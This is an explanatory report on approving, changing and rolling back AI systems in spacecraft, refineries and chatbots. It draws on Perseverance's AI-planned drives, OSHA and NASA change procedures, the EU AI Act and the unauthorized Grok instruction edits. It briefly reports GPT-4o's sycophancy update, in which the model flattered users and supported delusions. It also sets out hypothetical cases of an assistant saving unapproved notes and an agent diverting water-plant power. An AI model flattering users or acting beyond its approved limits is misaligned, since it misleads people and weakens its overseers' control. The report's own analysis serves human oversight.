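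The results cover only the 50- and 300-second delays, because differences in training distorted the runs with shorter delays. In Baseline, the crew's average workload rose from 3.25 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds, on a ten-point scale where anything above 3 is unsatisfactory. With the new tools, workload did not rise with the delay and may have fallen slightly. Both crew and ground found coordination harder at the longer delay and easier with the new tools. The crews completed about one fewer activity at 300 seconds than at 50, whichever tools they had.

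The flight controllers' workload seemed to rise with the delay in both configurations, though the evidence for this was weaker. Some controllers said the new tools gave them more to monitor. Better information therefore made the crew less dependent on the ground, but it didn't necessarily make the controllers' work easier.

One crew member followed the software's recommendation and reported that "the ground later confirmed but I had already completed the procedure". On the station today, the same repair might wait for the flight director's approval. With a one-way delay of 300 seconds, the crew would wait at least ten minutes for an answer, and the crew member who did not wait was evidently right. But if the software had diagnosed the wrong fault, the ground's objection would also have arrived after the repair. An agency that gives its crews diagnostic software should specify which recommended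 procedures they may start without waiting for approval, perhaps those they can easily undo.

Every crew used Baseline first and later repeated the same combination of delay and scenario type with the new tools. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement, though it less easily explains why the longer delay no longer raised the crew's workload. The crews also received all the tools together, so nobody can tell how much each one helped. The 300-second delay is close to the shortest a Mars crew would face. When Mars is farthest from Earth, an answer would take more than four times as long, and a crew might handle most faults without waiting for one.

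### What Perseverance decides for itself

Perseverance has software called AEGIS that can choose which rocks to examine with SuperCam, an instrument that fires a laser at them. In 2022 the mission team set the scientific objectives and approved the kind of rock in advance, and AEGIS then chose the individual rocks.

Brown (2026) reports in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* that a Mars rover is 93 percent accurate in picking its own laser targets. At that rate, about one choice in fourteen would be poor, which wastes a measurement but does not endanger the rover. Choosing a laser target is therefore a good decision to delegate, whereas a driving system that was wrong once in fourteen drives could soon end the mission.

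Human planners have long set the rover's route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where it starts a new set of instructions. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL gave this task to Anthropic's Claude models. NASA calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. JPL's account omits the model version, which investigators would have wanted to know if the rover had got stuck.

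The model ran on Earth. It analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic, it built the path from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

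Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes, a detail missing from JPL's account. Ground-level images that the model had not received showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover drivers divided the route there more finely. Anthropic benefits from a favorable account of its product, which makes its admission that people corrected the plan more credible. It is unclear whether the original route would have caused trouble. The simulation might have accepted it, since a digital twin can test the rover only against the terrain data it has been given.

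Once the rover had the plan, its navigation software, AutoNav, steered around obstacles between the waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation of the paths the rover evaluated from moment to moment on 10 December. The rover planners use the animation to understand afterwards why the software chose one path over another, which is a form of reconciliation.

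| Decision | Who or what made it | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of rock to study | Mission team | Made by people |
| Which rock to examine | AEGIS, on the rover | Of the objectives, in advance |
| Where to place the waypoints | Claude, on Earth, with changes by engineers | Of the plan, before transmission |
| How to steer between waypoints | AutoNav, on the rover | Of the route, but not of each turn |

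For the AI-planned drives, the engineers therefore gave the decisive approval on Earth, after the model had produced its route and before JPL transmitted it. They could have rejected the plan or drawn their own. They could also have stopped using Claude altogether without changing anything on the rover. After transmission, they could still have sent a stop command, but it would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive.

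The engineers expect Claude to halve the time it takes to plan a route. That is plausible, but the time saved depends on how thoroughly they keep checking the plans. If they used that time to plan twice as many drives with the same staff, they would also have twice as many routes to review.

### A spacecraft that nobody can command

AstroForge wants to go much further. The company plans to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 and send it no commands after it separates from the rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). In a post on 22 September 2026, the chief executive said he did not plan to include a radio that could receive commands. Autonomy-1 would still send data to the ground.

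Autonomy-1 will fly in Earth orbit, where a signal takes a fraction of a second, so AstroForge would be giving up all four control rights by choice, not because of distance. It could exercise them only before launch.

AstroForge lost a spacecraft, Odin, that it could not reliably command. *Odin't*, the company's account of this first deep-space mission, describes problems with ground stations during the most valuable hours of contact. Seven hours into the mission, an amateur radio operator in Germany picked up the first signal with a 22-metre dish. After 15 hours, a second signal suggested that Odin was still working. The team was trying to send commands while repairing its link to the spacecraft. A spacecraft that could look after itself would have depended less on those stations.

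That is a good reason to put more autonomy on board, but a weak reason to leave out the receiver. Odin might have done better with software that could carry on alone, but if that software had failed, a working command link would still have helped.

There are better arguments for having no receiver. Without one, the spacecraft cannot accept malicious commands from an intruder. The mission is also a fairer test of autonomy, because engineers cannot rescue the software from the ground and then claim it worked alone. They also have to deal with every foreseeable fault before launch instead of leaving some for the ground team. A company that hopes to send many spacecraft to distant asteroids might accept the loss of one cheap satellite in exchange for that discipline.

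Some decisions in orbit also have to be made faster than people can make them. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical military satellite that has seconds to avoid an approaching spacecraft. It attributes the problem to a "massive" signal delay, but a signal takes only about 0.12 seconds to reach the satellite's orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Most of the delay would come from people having to understand the warning and agree on a response. This supports letting the satellite dodge by itself, though its owner might still want to send it a command an hour later.

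The main argument against Autonomy-1's design is that engineers could not correct faults nobody had foreseen. If the software misread a sensor failure, they could watch the data arrive but could not intervene. Nor could they repair a programming error that would take ten minutes to fix on an ordinary satellite. If the spacecraft moved towards another company's satellite, AstroForge could not order it to turn aside. AstroForge's government could not make the company do so either, although space law makes states responsible for supervising their companies' missions.

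AstroForge intends to test the software on DeepSpace-2 first in shadow mode, in which the software makes decisions without carrying them out and engineers compare them with what the spacecraft did. Aerospace America reported in June 2026 that the company had finished assembling DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft due to travel in 2026 with IM-3, a lunar lander from Intuitive Machines. DeepSpace-2 would then spend three to nine months flying to an asteroid.

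The shadow test has almost certainly not flown yet. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Intuitive Machines targeted March or April 2027 for IM-3, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3*. If DeepSpace-2 still travels with the lander, it would reach its asteroid between June 2027 and January 2028. AstroForge may therefore have to delay Autonomy-1 or launch it before the test is complete.

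Even a complete test would leave some doubt. Suppose the software makes 300 decisions in shadow mode and the engineers find nothing wrong with any of them. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 1 in 20. An error rate a little below 1 percent would therefore be quite compatible with the result, and on a spacecraft that nobody can command, a single bad decision might end the mission. Shadow mode also spares the software the consequences of its own choices. If it recommends a poor turn and the spacecraft does not make it, the next decision starts from a good position.

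In Orbit Aerospace, a Californian startup, is developing an onboard AI system that can respond to faults during the radio blackout of re-entry. The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy* reports that the system is due to fly in shadow mode in early 2027. The company wants ground operators to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which usually means that they supervise the system and can intervene but do not approve each action. This is partly because nobody could staff a control room for every satellite in a very large fleet.

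AstroForge could keep a similar power by giving Autonomy-1 a receiver that accepts one authenticated command, to turn off the engine and enter safe mode. If nobody sent it, the spacecraft would still have completed its mission without commands from the ground. The receiver would add some weight and give intruders something to attack, and a false command could end the mission early. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a first flight in Earth orbit, near other people's satellites.

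## Approving changes to a deployed AI system

AstroForge will have no way to change Autonomy-1 once it is in orbit. The refinery's furnace assistant has the opposite problem, since the vendor, the plant's engineers and perhaps the assistant itself can change it in minutes while the furnace is running. Chemical plants already use a procedure called management of change to decide which modifications to allow, and space agencies have a similar one for flight software, but both procedures work only if somebody knows about a change before it is made.

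### Management of change in a plant

OSHA's process-safety rule requires employers to have written procedures for changing a hazardous process, including its chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the controller's limit on the assistant's setpoints from 380 to 385 °C so the unit can process a heavier crude oil. She first files a request with the technical basis for the change and its duration. Reviewers then look for hazards. At 385 °C, for example, coke might build up faster in the tubes, and if a thermometer reads low, the tubes would be hotter than anyone thinks.

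The rule requires the plant's procedure to cover authorization but does not say which role must approve the request. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* suggests that one authorized person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex one, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

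The employer must train the people whose work the change affects, including contractors, before the affected part of the process starts up. It must also update the operating procedures and, in this case, the record of safe limits. A change large enough to alter that record requires a final check before start-up, to confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and the training is complete.

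That last step doesn't suit software well. The rule requires it before hazardous chemicals enter the process, but an engineer can load new software when the furnace is already full of hot oil. The refinery should therefore treat switching the assistant back on as a start-up and finish the training and checks first.

Some decisions do not need this procedure. Under OSHA's guidelines, an operator may choose 370 °C instead of 365 °C when both are within the established limits. The rule also exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new thermometer of the same type. Temporary changes do need the procedure, and the guidelines warn that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody sets a time limit and monitors it.

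The guidelines also list "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks. The guidelines are not binding, but they make it hard for a plant to argue that software is exempt.

### Baselines and change boards for flight software

NASA (2022) requires the manager of a software project to list the items under control, including code, data, tools, models and scripts, and their versions. The manager must also name who may authorize changes to each item and who may make them. Audits then check that the software matches its records. The AI model that planned Perseverance's route in December 2025 and its version would seem to belong on such a list.

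Engineers assess each change against a baseline, an agreed description of the system at one point in time. NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, describes four baselines. The functional baseline sets out what the whole system must do, and the allocated baseline divides those requirements among its parts. The product baseline describes the detailed design, and the as-deployed baseline describes the system that reviewers have judged ready for flight. An AI assistant's as-deployed baseline would have to cover every layer of the configuration, because a record of the model version alone would not show an edit to the assistant's instructions.

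A configuration control board decides on changes to a baseline. Its chair has authority over changes to the project, and its members can make commitments for the teams they represent. NASA calls a change major if it has a significant effect on, for example, safety, cost or the training of operators. By that definition, a model update could be major even if it fixed a fault, because mission controllers might have to relearn when to trust the assistant.

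NASA's *SWE-082*, guidance on authorizing software changes, explains that a board usually approves, defers or rejects a change request, and should record its reasons. A specialist in software assurance, who checks that the project follows its procedures, should have a vote on every board. Minor changes can go to a smaller group, and on a small project one person may decide. Changes to code already in use may need higher-level approval than changes to the same code during development.

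NASA also distinguishes a change from a waiver, which releases a project from a requirement but leaves the baseline unchanged. If mission control used a waiver to let an assistant exceed its power limit for one afternoon, the old limit would still apply the next morning.

OSHA's procedure focuses on what reviewers must consider, while NASA's adds a precise record of what is being changed and who may change it. A plant with an AI assistant also needs that record because some changes to the assistant are hard to see.

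### Which changes to an AI system count

A vendor might replace a refinery's hosted model overnight. If the assistant can write setpoints, the update is a revision to the plant's control program and should go through the refinery's change procedure. If the assistant only gives advice, the refinery could argue that the process hasn't changed, but operators who follow the new advice may run the furnace differently.

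The vendor might also call the new version a replacement in kind, but whether it is one depends on the design specification. If the specification only requires recommendations to lie between 340 and 380 °C, a model that always recommended 380 °C would satisfy it. A better specification would include several hundred recorded furnace situations and limit how far a new version's recommendations may differ from the accepted version's.

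The refinery cannot review an update it does not know about. OSHA places separate duties on contractors, but these cover work on or adjacent to the process, and updating a model from another city hardly fits that description. The duty to manage the change therefore stays with the refinery, which has to secure the vendor's cooperation by contract. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of their AI features. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. Neither would guarantee advance notice of every update, so the refinery should ask for that too.

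An edit to the assistant's instructions needs the same review as a program revision, even if it looks like a correction to a document. For example, telling the assistant to put fuel savings ahead of a steady temperature could alter its recommendations as much as new code would.

Moving a threshold is the clearest case of a change that needs approval, since OSHA's guidelines name alarms and interlocks, and the employer must keep its record of safe limits up to date. In practice, a threshold can be hard to recognize. If a slider labelled "sensitivity" in the vendor's software sets when the assistant warns of an overheating tube, moving it changes an alarm.

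The vendor may retrain the model on new data and release a new version, which the refinery can treat like any other update. But if the model adjusts itself continuously, the refinery has no request to review and no version to approve. CISA recommends refining models with new data but also validating them in simulation before deployment. A plant can do both only if it separates learning from use. One copy of the model could learn from the day's readings while the accepted copy kept running, and the plant would switch to the new copy after testing it.

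An AI system can also become less accurate without changing. If the refinery switches to a crude oil that is missing from the model's training data, the model may give worse advice. OSHA's guidelines already treat a change of raw material as a change to the process. The form for the new crude should therefore include a check that the assistant still works with it.

Stored memory is the hardest layer to control. Suppose the assistant notices that one thermometer disagrees with two others and saves a note telling itself to disregard it. The note affects every later recommendation, yet nobody requested or approved it. If the assistant saved 20 notes a day and a full review of each took six working hours, the refinery would need

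20 × 365 × 6 = 43,800 hours a year

or about 24 full-time employees. It makes more sense to delete most notes automatically at the end of a shift and have a person approve the few that should last.

Neither OSHA nor NASA prescribes who should approve each of these changes. The table suggests an arrangement that fits their procedures.

| Change | Approval at a plant | Approval on a space mission |
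|---|---|---|
| Vendor updates the hosted model | Process engineer and safety department, after tests on recorded situations | Project change board |
| Someone edits the instructions | Process engineer, plus the safety department if the edit affects limits or alarms | Software change board |
| Someone moves a threshold | Operations, maintenance and safety departments | Project change board, unless the new value is within a range it has already approved |
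| The system learns from new data | Same as for a model update, before the retrained copy goes into use | Same as for a model update |
| The agent saves a lasting note | Process engineer, in a weekly batch | Controller responsible for the equipment concerned |

### The edits to Grok's instructions

In 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's procedure for reviewing edits to its model's instructions. In February, users found that the company's chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owned xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the edit without asking for approval, and the company removed the instructions.

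On 14 May, at about 3:15 am Pacific time, someone edited Grok's instructions again. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. The company acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its existing code review, but it did not name the person or explain how they did it.

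The company promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without review. It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publication helps outsiders notice an odd edit, but only if the published text is what the model receives.

The new review step also did not cover every way instructions can change. In July, according to xAI, an update to other code put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. A reviewer who looked only at edits to the current instructions could have missed the change.

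Millions of people could see Grok's answers, so the strange ones attracted attention quickly. Perhaps five operators would see the furnace assistant's recommendations, and a target two degrees too high would not look strange to any of them. A plant therefore has more reason than a chatbot company to block an unapproved edit before it takes effect.

### Making the approval hard to bypass

The refinery can block unapproved updates through version pinning, in which its software requests one named version of the model instead of the newest. The model should then stay the same until somebody at the refinery changes the name, as long as the vendor keeps that version available. The refinery cannot inspect the vendor's cloud to confirm this, but it can ask the assistant the same test questions every night and watch for a shift in the answers. One different answer proves little, since developers usually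 build some randomness into language models.

A pin leaves the instructions and the other layers unprotected. A signed configuration can cover them all. Software first computes a fingerprint

h = H(model version, instructions, permissions, limits, approved memory)

where H is a function that turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing a single character of the instructions produces a different code. The people who approve the configuration sign h with digital keys that only they hold. Before the assistant starts, and again whenever a file changes, the plant's software recomputes the fingerprint and refuses to run the assistant if it does not match the signed one. Such a check would probably have caught the return of Grok's outdated instructions, provided it covered the text that actually reached the model. For a hosted model, the fingerprint can include only the name of the version,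 so the refinery still has to trust the vendor to supply it.

The plant can require signatures from both the engineer who wants the change and a safety specialist, so that neither can change the assistant alone. The plant can use the signatures to check who approved the configuration and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the configuration is good. The specialist's signature adds little protection if she signs every request without reviewing it.

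Role-based access attaches permissions to jobs. An operator might be allowed to tighten the assistant's limits but not widen them, and the vendor might be allowed to upload a new version but not activate it. Tallam argues that such systems suit AI agents badly because they usually assess one request at a time. For example, an assistant might be allowed to read the vendor's advisories and to make minor wording changes to its own instructions. Each permission seems harmless, but together they allow a forged advisory to become an instruction. The simplest remedy is to let the assistant propose edits but not apply them.

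Tallam also points out that when a person delegates to an agent and that agent calls another, existing systems often consider only the last agent in the chain. However, if the assistant uses an engineer's login to change a limit, the log will attribute the change to the engineer instead of the assistant. CISA therefore recommends that logs give the AI system an identity distinct from those of users and other machines.

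Each change in the log should still be traceable to a person. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that every consequential decision should have a named person attached to it, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. An agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record made before anyone acts on the decision, and want it to show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and whether the decision could still be undone.

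Naming one person could make her a scapegoat for a decision that several departments shared. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate this and want the record to preserve the wider chain of evidence and responsibility as well. They argue for their proposal from the example of older institutions, and no plant has tried it. It would be easy to try, however, because a change form already has a line for a signature. The refinery would need to add a line for objections and require an answer to each before the change takes effect.

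### Approving software that nobody has read

The person who approves a change may be unable to inspect it in detail. No engineer can read a neural network's numbers and predict its advice. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone in a similar position, a woman with no formal software training who used AI agents to build and maintain a healthcare practice's platform, including scheduling and payroll. She could not have written it herself and did not try to check it line by line.

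One agent wrote the code, and a separate agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed it. She then tried the change on a private test version of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to live data. They could propose lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to store.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended, but less well for things she couldn't. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. In a hypothetical case where 100 checks should run, 90 return a result and 88 pass, that method gives a pass rate of 98 percent, while counting the missing checks as failures gives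 88 percent.

In the most serious incident, a monitor authorized to make automatic repairs misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted a repair, which disrupted the platform. A monitor with authority to restart a furnace assistant could make the same error. It would be safer for the monitor to raise an alarm, or to switch to fallback control once and then wait for a person.

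She began having failures recreated on purpose to see whether the checks caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82 percent. The researchers do not claim that this made the platform secure.

The evidence comes from two interviews and six months of records about one person and one platform. That person helped design the arrangement she described, which may have made her account too favourable, although the researchers checked it against the records where they could. There was no comparison platform without these controls, so nobody knows whether they reduced the number of defects. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind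 spots.

A payroll fault is also much easier to correct than a burst furnace tube. The case still shows a plant what an approver who cannot read the software should ask for. The refinery's change form could state how many tests should have run, how many returned a result, and when somebody last confirmed that each test could fail.

### When a change makes the plant the provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that approves a change to an AI system can also take on the legal duties of its provider. The Act places most duties for a high-risk system on the provider, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 25* page explains that a company using such a system becomes its provider if it substantially modifies the system or puts its own brand on it. A company also becomes the provider if it gives an AI system a new purpose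 that makes it high-risk. According to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a substantial modification makes the company the provider when the system "remains a high-risk AI system" afterwards.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the system was assessed for.

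Suppose a plant that supplies heat to a European city buys an AI system that shuts down a boiler when it predicts a dangerous rise in pressure. The Act lists safety components used in supplying heating as high-risk, so the vendor has assessed the system. The assessment allows for monthly retraining on data from the same boilers, and the plant can do that retraining without becoming the provider.

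Then the plant's engineers replace the vendor's model with one they have trained themselves. The new model causes fewer unnecessary shutdowns but misses more dangerous pressure rises. The vendor did not foresee a different model in its assessment, and the change affects accuracy, which the Act regulates. The plant has probably become the provider and taken on the provider's duties.

A plant could give an AI assistant a new, high-risk purpose without changing its model. This would happen if the plant bought an assistant that only predicted when boilers would need maintenance, and its engineers then connected the predictions to the shutdown valve. The work might appear on the plant's change form as a small wiring job.

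*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out that AI systems change often, so it matters in practice which changes count as substantial modifications. The EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on this, and the high-risk rules will apply only from late 2027 or 2028. Until the guidelines appear, a plant cannot be sure how far it can retrain a system or rewrite its instructions before the change counts as substantial.

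The rule could discourage useful changes. A plant might keep a poor model in service because replacing it would bring new legal duties. The vendor can reduce that risk by listing in its original assessment the changes it expects customers to make, with limits and tests for each. The plant's change form should then include a field for whether the change is on that list, so that someone checks before the engineers connect the valve.

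## Reverting to an earlier state and returning to service

A change can pass every review and still turn out badly. People at the refinery may then say they want to revert, which can mean three things. They may want to restore an earlier version of the furnace assistant. They may want to return to the control method the plant used before the assistant, such as a conventional controller. Or they may want to try to undo what the assistant did, for example by cancelling an order it placed.

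Falling back is usually quickest because the operator can often do it with a mode switch, without the vendor's help. Restoring depends on whether somebody kept the earlier version. Undoing what the assistant did may be impossible. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a harmless example. Anthropic tested whether Claude could run an office vending machine, and at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Restoring an earlier version of Claude, or putting a person in charge of the machine, would not have recovered the PlayStation.

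### What a rollback needs

Software developers usually call restoring an earlier version a "rollback". (Tallam uses the word for undoing an agent's effects.) The refinery needs five things for a rollback and must arrange most of them before anything goes wrong.

| What the refinery needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A known good state | People restore a version that has the same fault |
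| The old model, either as a stored file or as a pinned version the vendor still runs | There is nothing to restore, and the furnace stays on fallback control |
| The instructions and tools that belonged to the old model | The old model may misread the new instructions or call a tool that no longer exists |
| Data in a form the old model can read | The old model may take a temperature in kelvin for one in degrees Celsius |
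| A plant that can accept the change | The old model starts work on equipment or crude oil that nobody tested it with |

The version before the latest update is not always a known good state. If the vendor updated the assistant on Monday and again on Thursday, and Monday's update introduced a fault that nobody noticed, going back one version leaves the fault in place.

Restoring only the model can also create a new problem. Apart from the on/off state, the assistant's configuration has five layers. If an update changes all five, there are

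2⁵ = 32

ways to combine old and new layers. The refinery has tested two of them, all old and all new. An engineer who puts back the old model at night and leaves the other four layers alone is running one of the 30 untested combinations. It may well work, but nobody has checked.

Microsoft's internal standard for AI products, which Perez surveyed, requires developers to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. The refinery should ask its vendor how long its rollback takes and then rehearse it, since an untested plan may omit a file or a password. During the rollback, the furnace has to run on fallback control. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, and that recovery takes longer when nobody can explain a model's decisions.

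On a spacecraft, the old model should already be on board. Suppose the file is 2 gigabytes and mission control can send 100 kilobits a second for one hour a day. Sending the file would take

16,000,000 ÷ 100 = 160,000 seconds

or about 44 hours, which means 45 days of contact. If the spacecraft has kept the old file, mission control only has to send a short command to switch to it.

### A revert by the clock

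Suppose the refinery's assistant can write furnace setpoints, send work orders to maintenance, dose a chemical that keeps the tubes clean, and save notes for itself. At 09:00 the refinery installs a new version. At 14:00 the operator notices that the assistant has been raising the furnace temperature for no good reason and switches the controller out of AI mode. The vendor restores the old version at 14:20.

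The rollback affects only the assistant's later actions. At one setpoint every five minutes, the new version has already written about 60 setpoints and taken other actions.

| What the new version did | Situation at 14:20 | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the fuel valve further | The furnace is still too hot | The operator lowers the temperature gradually |
| Sent three work orders | A technician has already removed a burner for cleaning | The supervisor cancels the other two orders and has the burner put back |
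| Used 200 litres of the chemical | The chemical is in the process and nobody can recover it | The storekeeper orders more |
| Saved nine notes | One note tells the assistant to ignore a working thermometer | The process engineer reads all nine and deletes the bad ones |
| Scheduled a temperature rise for 15:00 | The command is still in the queue | The control engineer deletes it within 40 minutes |

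The scheduled temperature rise is the most urgent. If nobody deletes it and the controller is back in AI mode by 15:00, the furnace will heat up on a schedule set by a version that is no longer running. The operator would probably blame the restored version.

Reverting the notes takes more judgement. Reloading the 09:00 copy of the memory would remove the note about the thermometer, but also a correct note from 11:30 that a pump is out for repair. The restored assistant might then recommend settings that rely on that pump.

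The update may not have caused the bad advice. If the refinery switched to a different crude oil at 10:00, the old version might make the same mistake. Engineers can check by giving both versions the readings from 14:00. If both recommend the higher temperature, the rollback has not fixed the problem and the furnace should stay on fallback control.

This check is possible only if somebody copies the new version's configuration and logs before the rollback overwrites them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to preserve model weights and operating data when the government orders a stop. No other American proposal that Perez examined requires this.

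### When there is no way back

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rollbacks will work for AI agents. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return the system to, and there may be none if an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. Gardhouse and colleagues think the EU's AI Act overlooks this. The Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer reverse an output and halt the system in a safe state, which assumes that both are technically feasible.

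This criticism slightly overstates the requirement, because the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Reversing an output is also easier than reversing its consequences. A vendor could perhaps comply by letting the operator withdraw a setpoint, even if the setpoint had already damaged the furnace. On that reading, the requirement is feasible but protects the plant less than it seems to.

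A plant's safe state may be very different from its earlier state. Engineers defined safe states for furnaces long before AI, and an operator can usually reach one through an orderly shutdown. But if the furnace ran too hot for five hours, the coke that built up in its tubes will stay there until somebody removes it. If an assistant adds the wrong ingredient to a chemical reactor, the operator may be able to stop the reaction safely and still lose the whole batch.

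Some effects are reversible but last too long. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts power from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Somebody halts the agent, but the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

A spacecraft can use up things that nobody can replace. Suppose an AI system on a distant probe fires the engine by mistake and changes the probe's speed by 5 metres a second. Mission control finds out and responds three hours later. Ignoring gravity, the probe is by then

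5 × 10,800 = 54,000 metres

or 54 kilometres from where it should be. Firing the engine the other way cancels the unwanted speed, but the probe is still 54 kilometres off course and has now spent the fuel twice. Safe mode would keep it alive without returning either the position or the fuel. If the AI system had released a parachute instead, there would be nothing to reverse. The argument of Gardhouse and colleagues is therefore stronger for spacecraft than for most continuous plants, and strongest for actions that can happen only once.

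Delaying such actions before they take effect may be more useful than rolling them back. Perez proposes that the law require a delay for specified actions, to give an authorized person time to intervene. For example, a company might hold a payment before settlement or keep deleted files recoverable. Perez would limit the requirement to actions harmful enough to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

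The delay must be long enough for people to notice the fault, which took five hours in the refinery example. If the assistant had sent work orders at a steady rate and the plant had held each one for 30 minutes, freezing the queue at 14:00 would have caught only those sent after 13:30, or 10 percent of them. Holding them until the end of the shift would have caught them all. An order to clean a working burner can wait that long, but a furnace setpoint held for eight hours would be useless, so setpoints need tight limits instead.

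### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

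OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent two days watching internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some users may therefore have had the faulty version for about five days.

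The quick edit was a sensible way to limit the harm during the rollback. A refinery could do the same by telling its assistant to recommend only small changes, but it would then be running a new model with instructions nobody had tested with it. For a furnace, fallback control would usually be safer.

OpenAI was better placed than most plants to roll back a model because it had the old version, ran the service and needed no other company's permission. The refinery would depend on its vendor, which might depend on another company for the model. But restoring an assistant at one site should be a much smaller job than restoring ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In both cases, a rollback cannot withdraw advice that people have already acted on.

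It is unclear who at OpenAI approved the update or ordered the rollback, because the company's account uses "we" throughout and gives no names or roles. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests looked good and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later described the decision to release it as "the wrong call".

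The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. None of its tests before release measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each release and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. These changes should make a bad update less likely, but they do not make a rollback faster or establish who may order one.

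### Who may approve a return to service

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because aircraft, like furnaces, can kill people when they fail. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days later. OpenAI could restore an earlier version within days, but Perez describes the MAX's fault as a design flaw involving flight-control software, a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. The MAX had no sound earlier version to restore, so Boeing and the FAA had to create a new known good state.

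This required a software change, new pilot training and a review by the regulator. The FAA then issued a directive listing the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. The agency had taken a similar approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and let it return once airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases the FAA wanted proof that the danger was gone, but its grounding order did not set a return date or require the accident investigation to finish first.

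A refinery needs separate approvals for restoring the old version of the assistant and for returning the new version to service after a repair. The shift supervisor could approve restoring the old version at 14:20, provided the form for the morning's update had already authorized a rollback and the plant was still in a condition the old version could handle. Returning the repaired version to service should need approval from someone who neither requested nor made the change, such as a safety engineer. On a space mission, the flight director could approve a return to the old version, and the project's change board could approve a corrected one.

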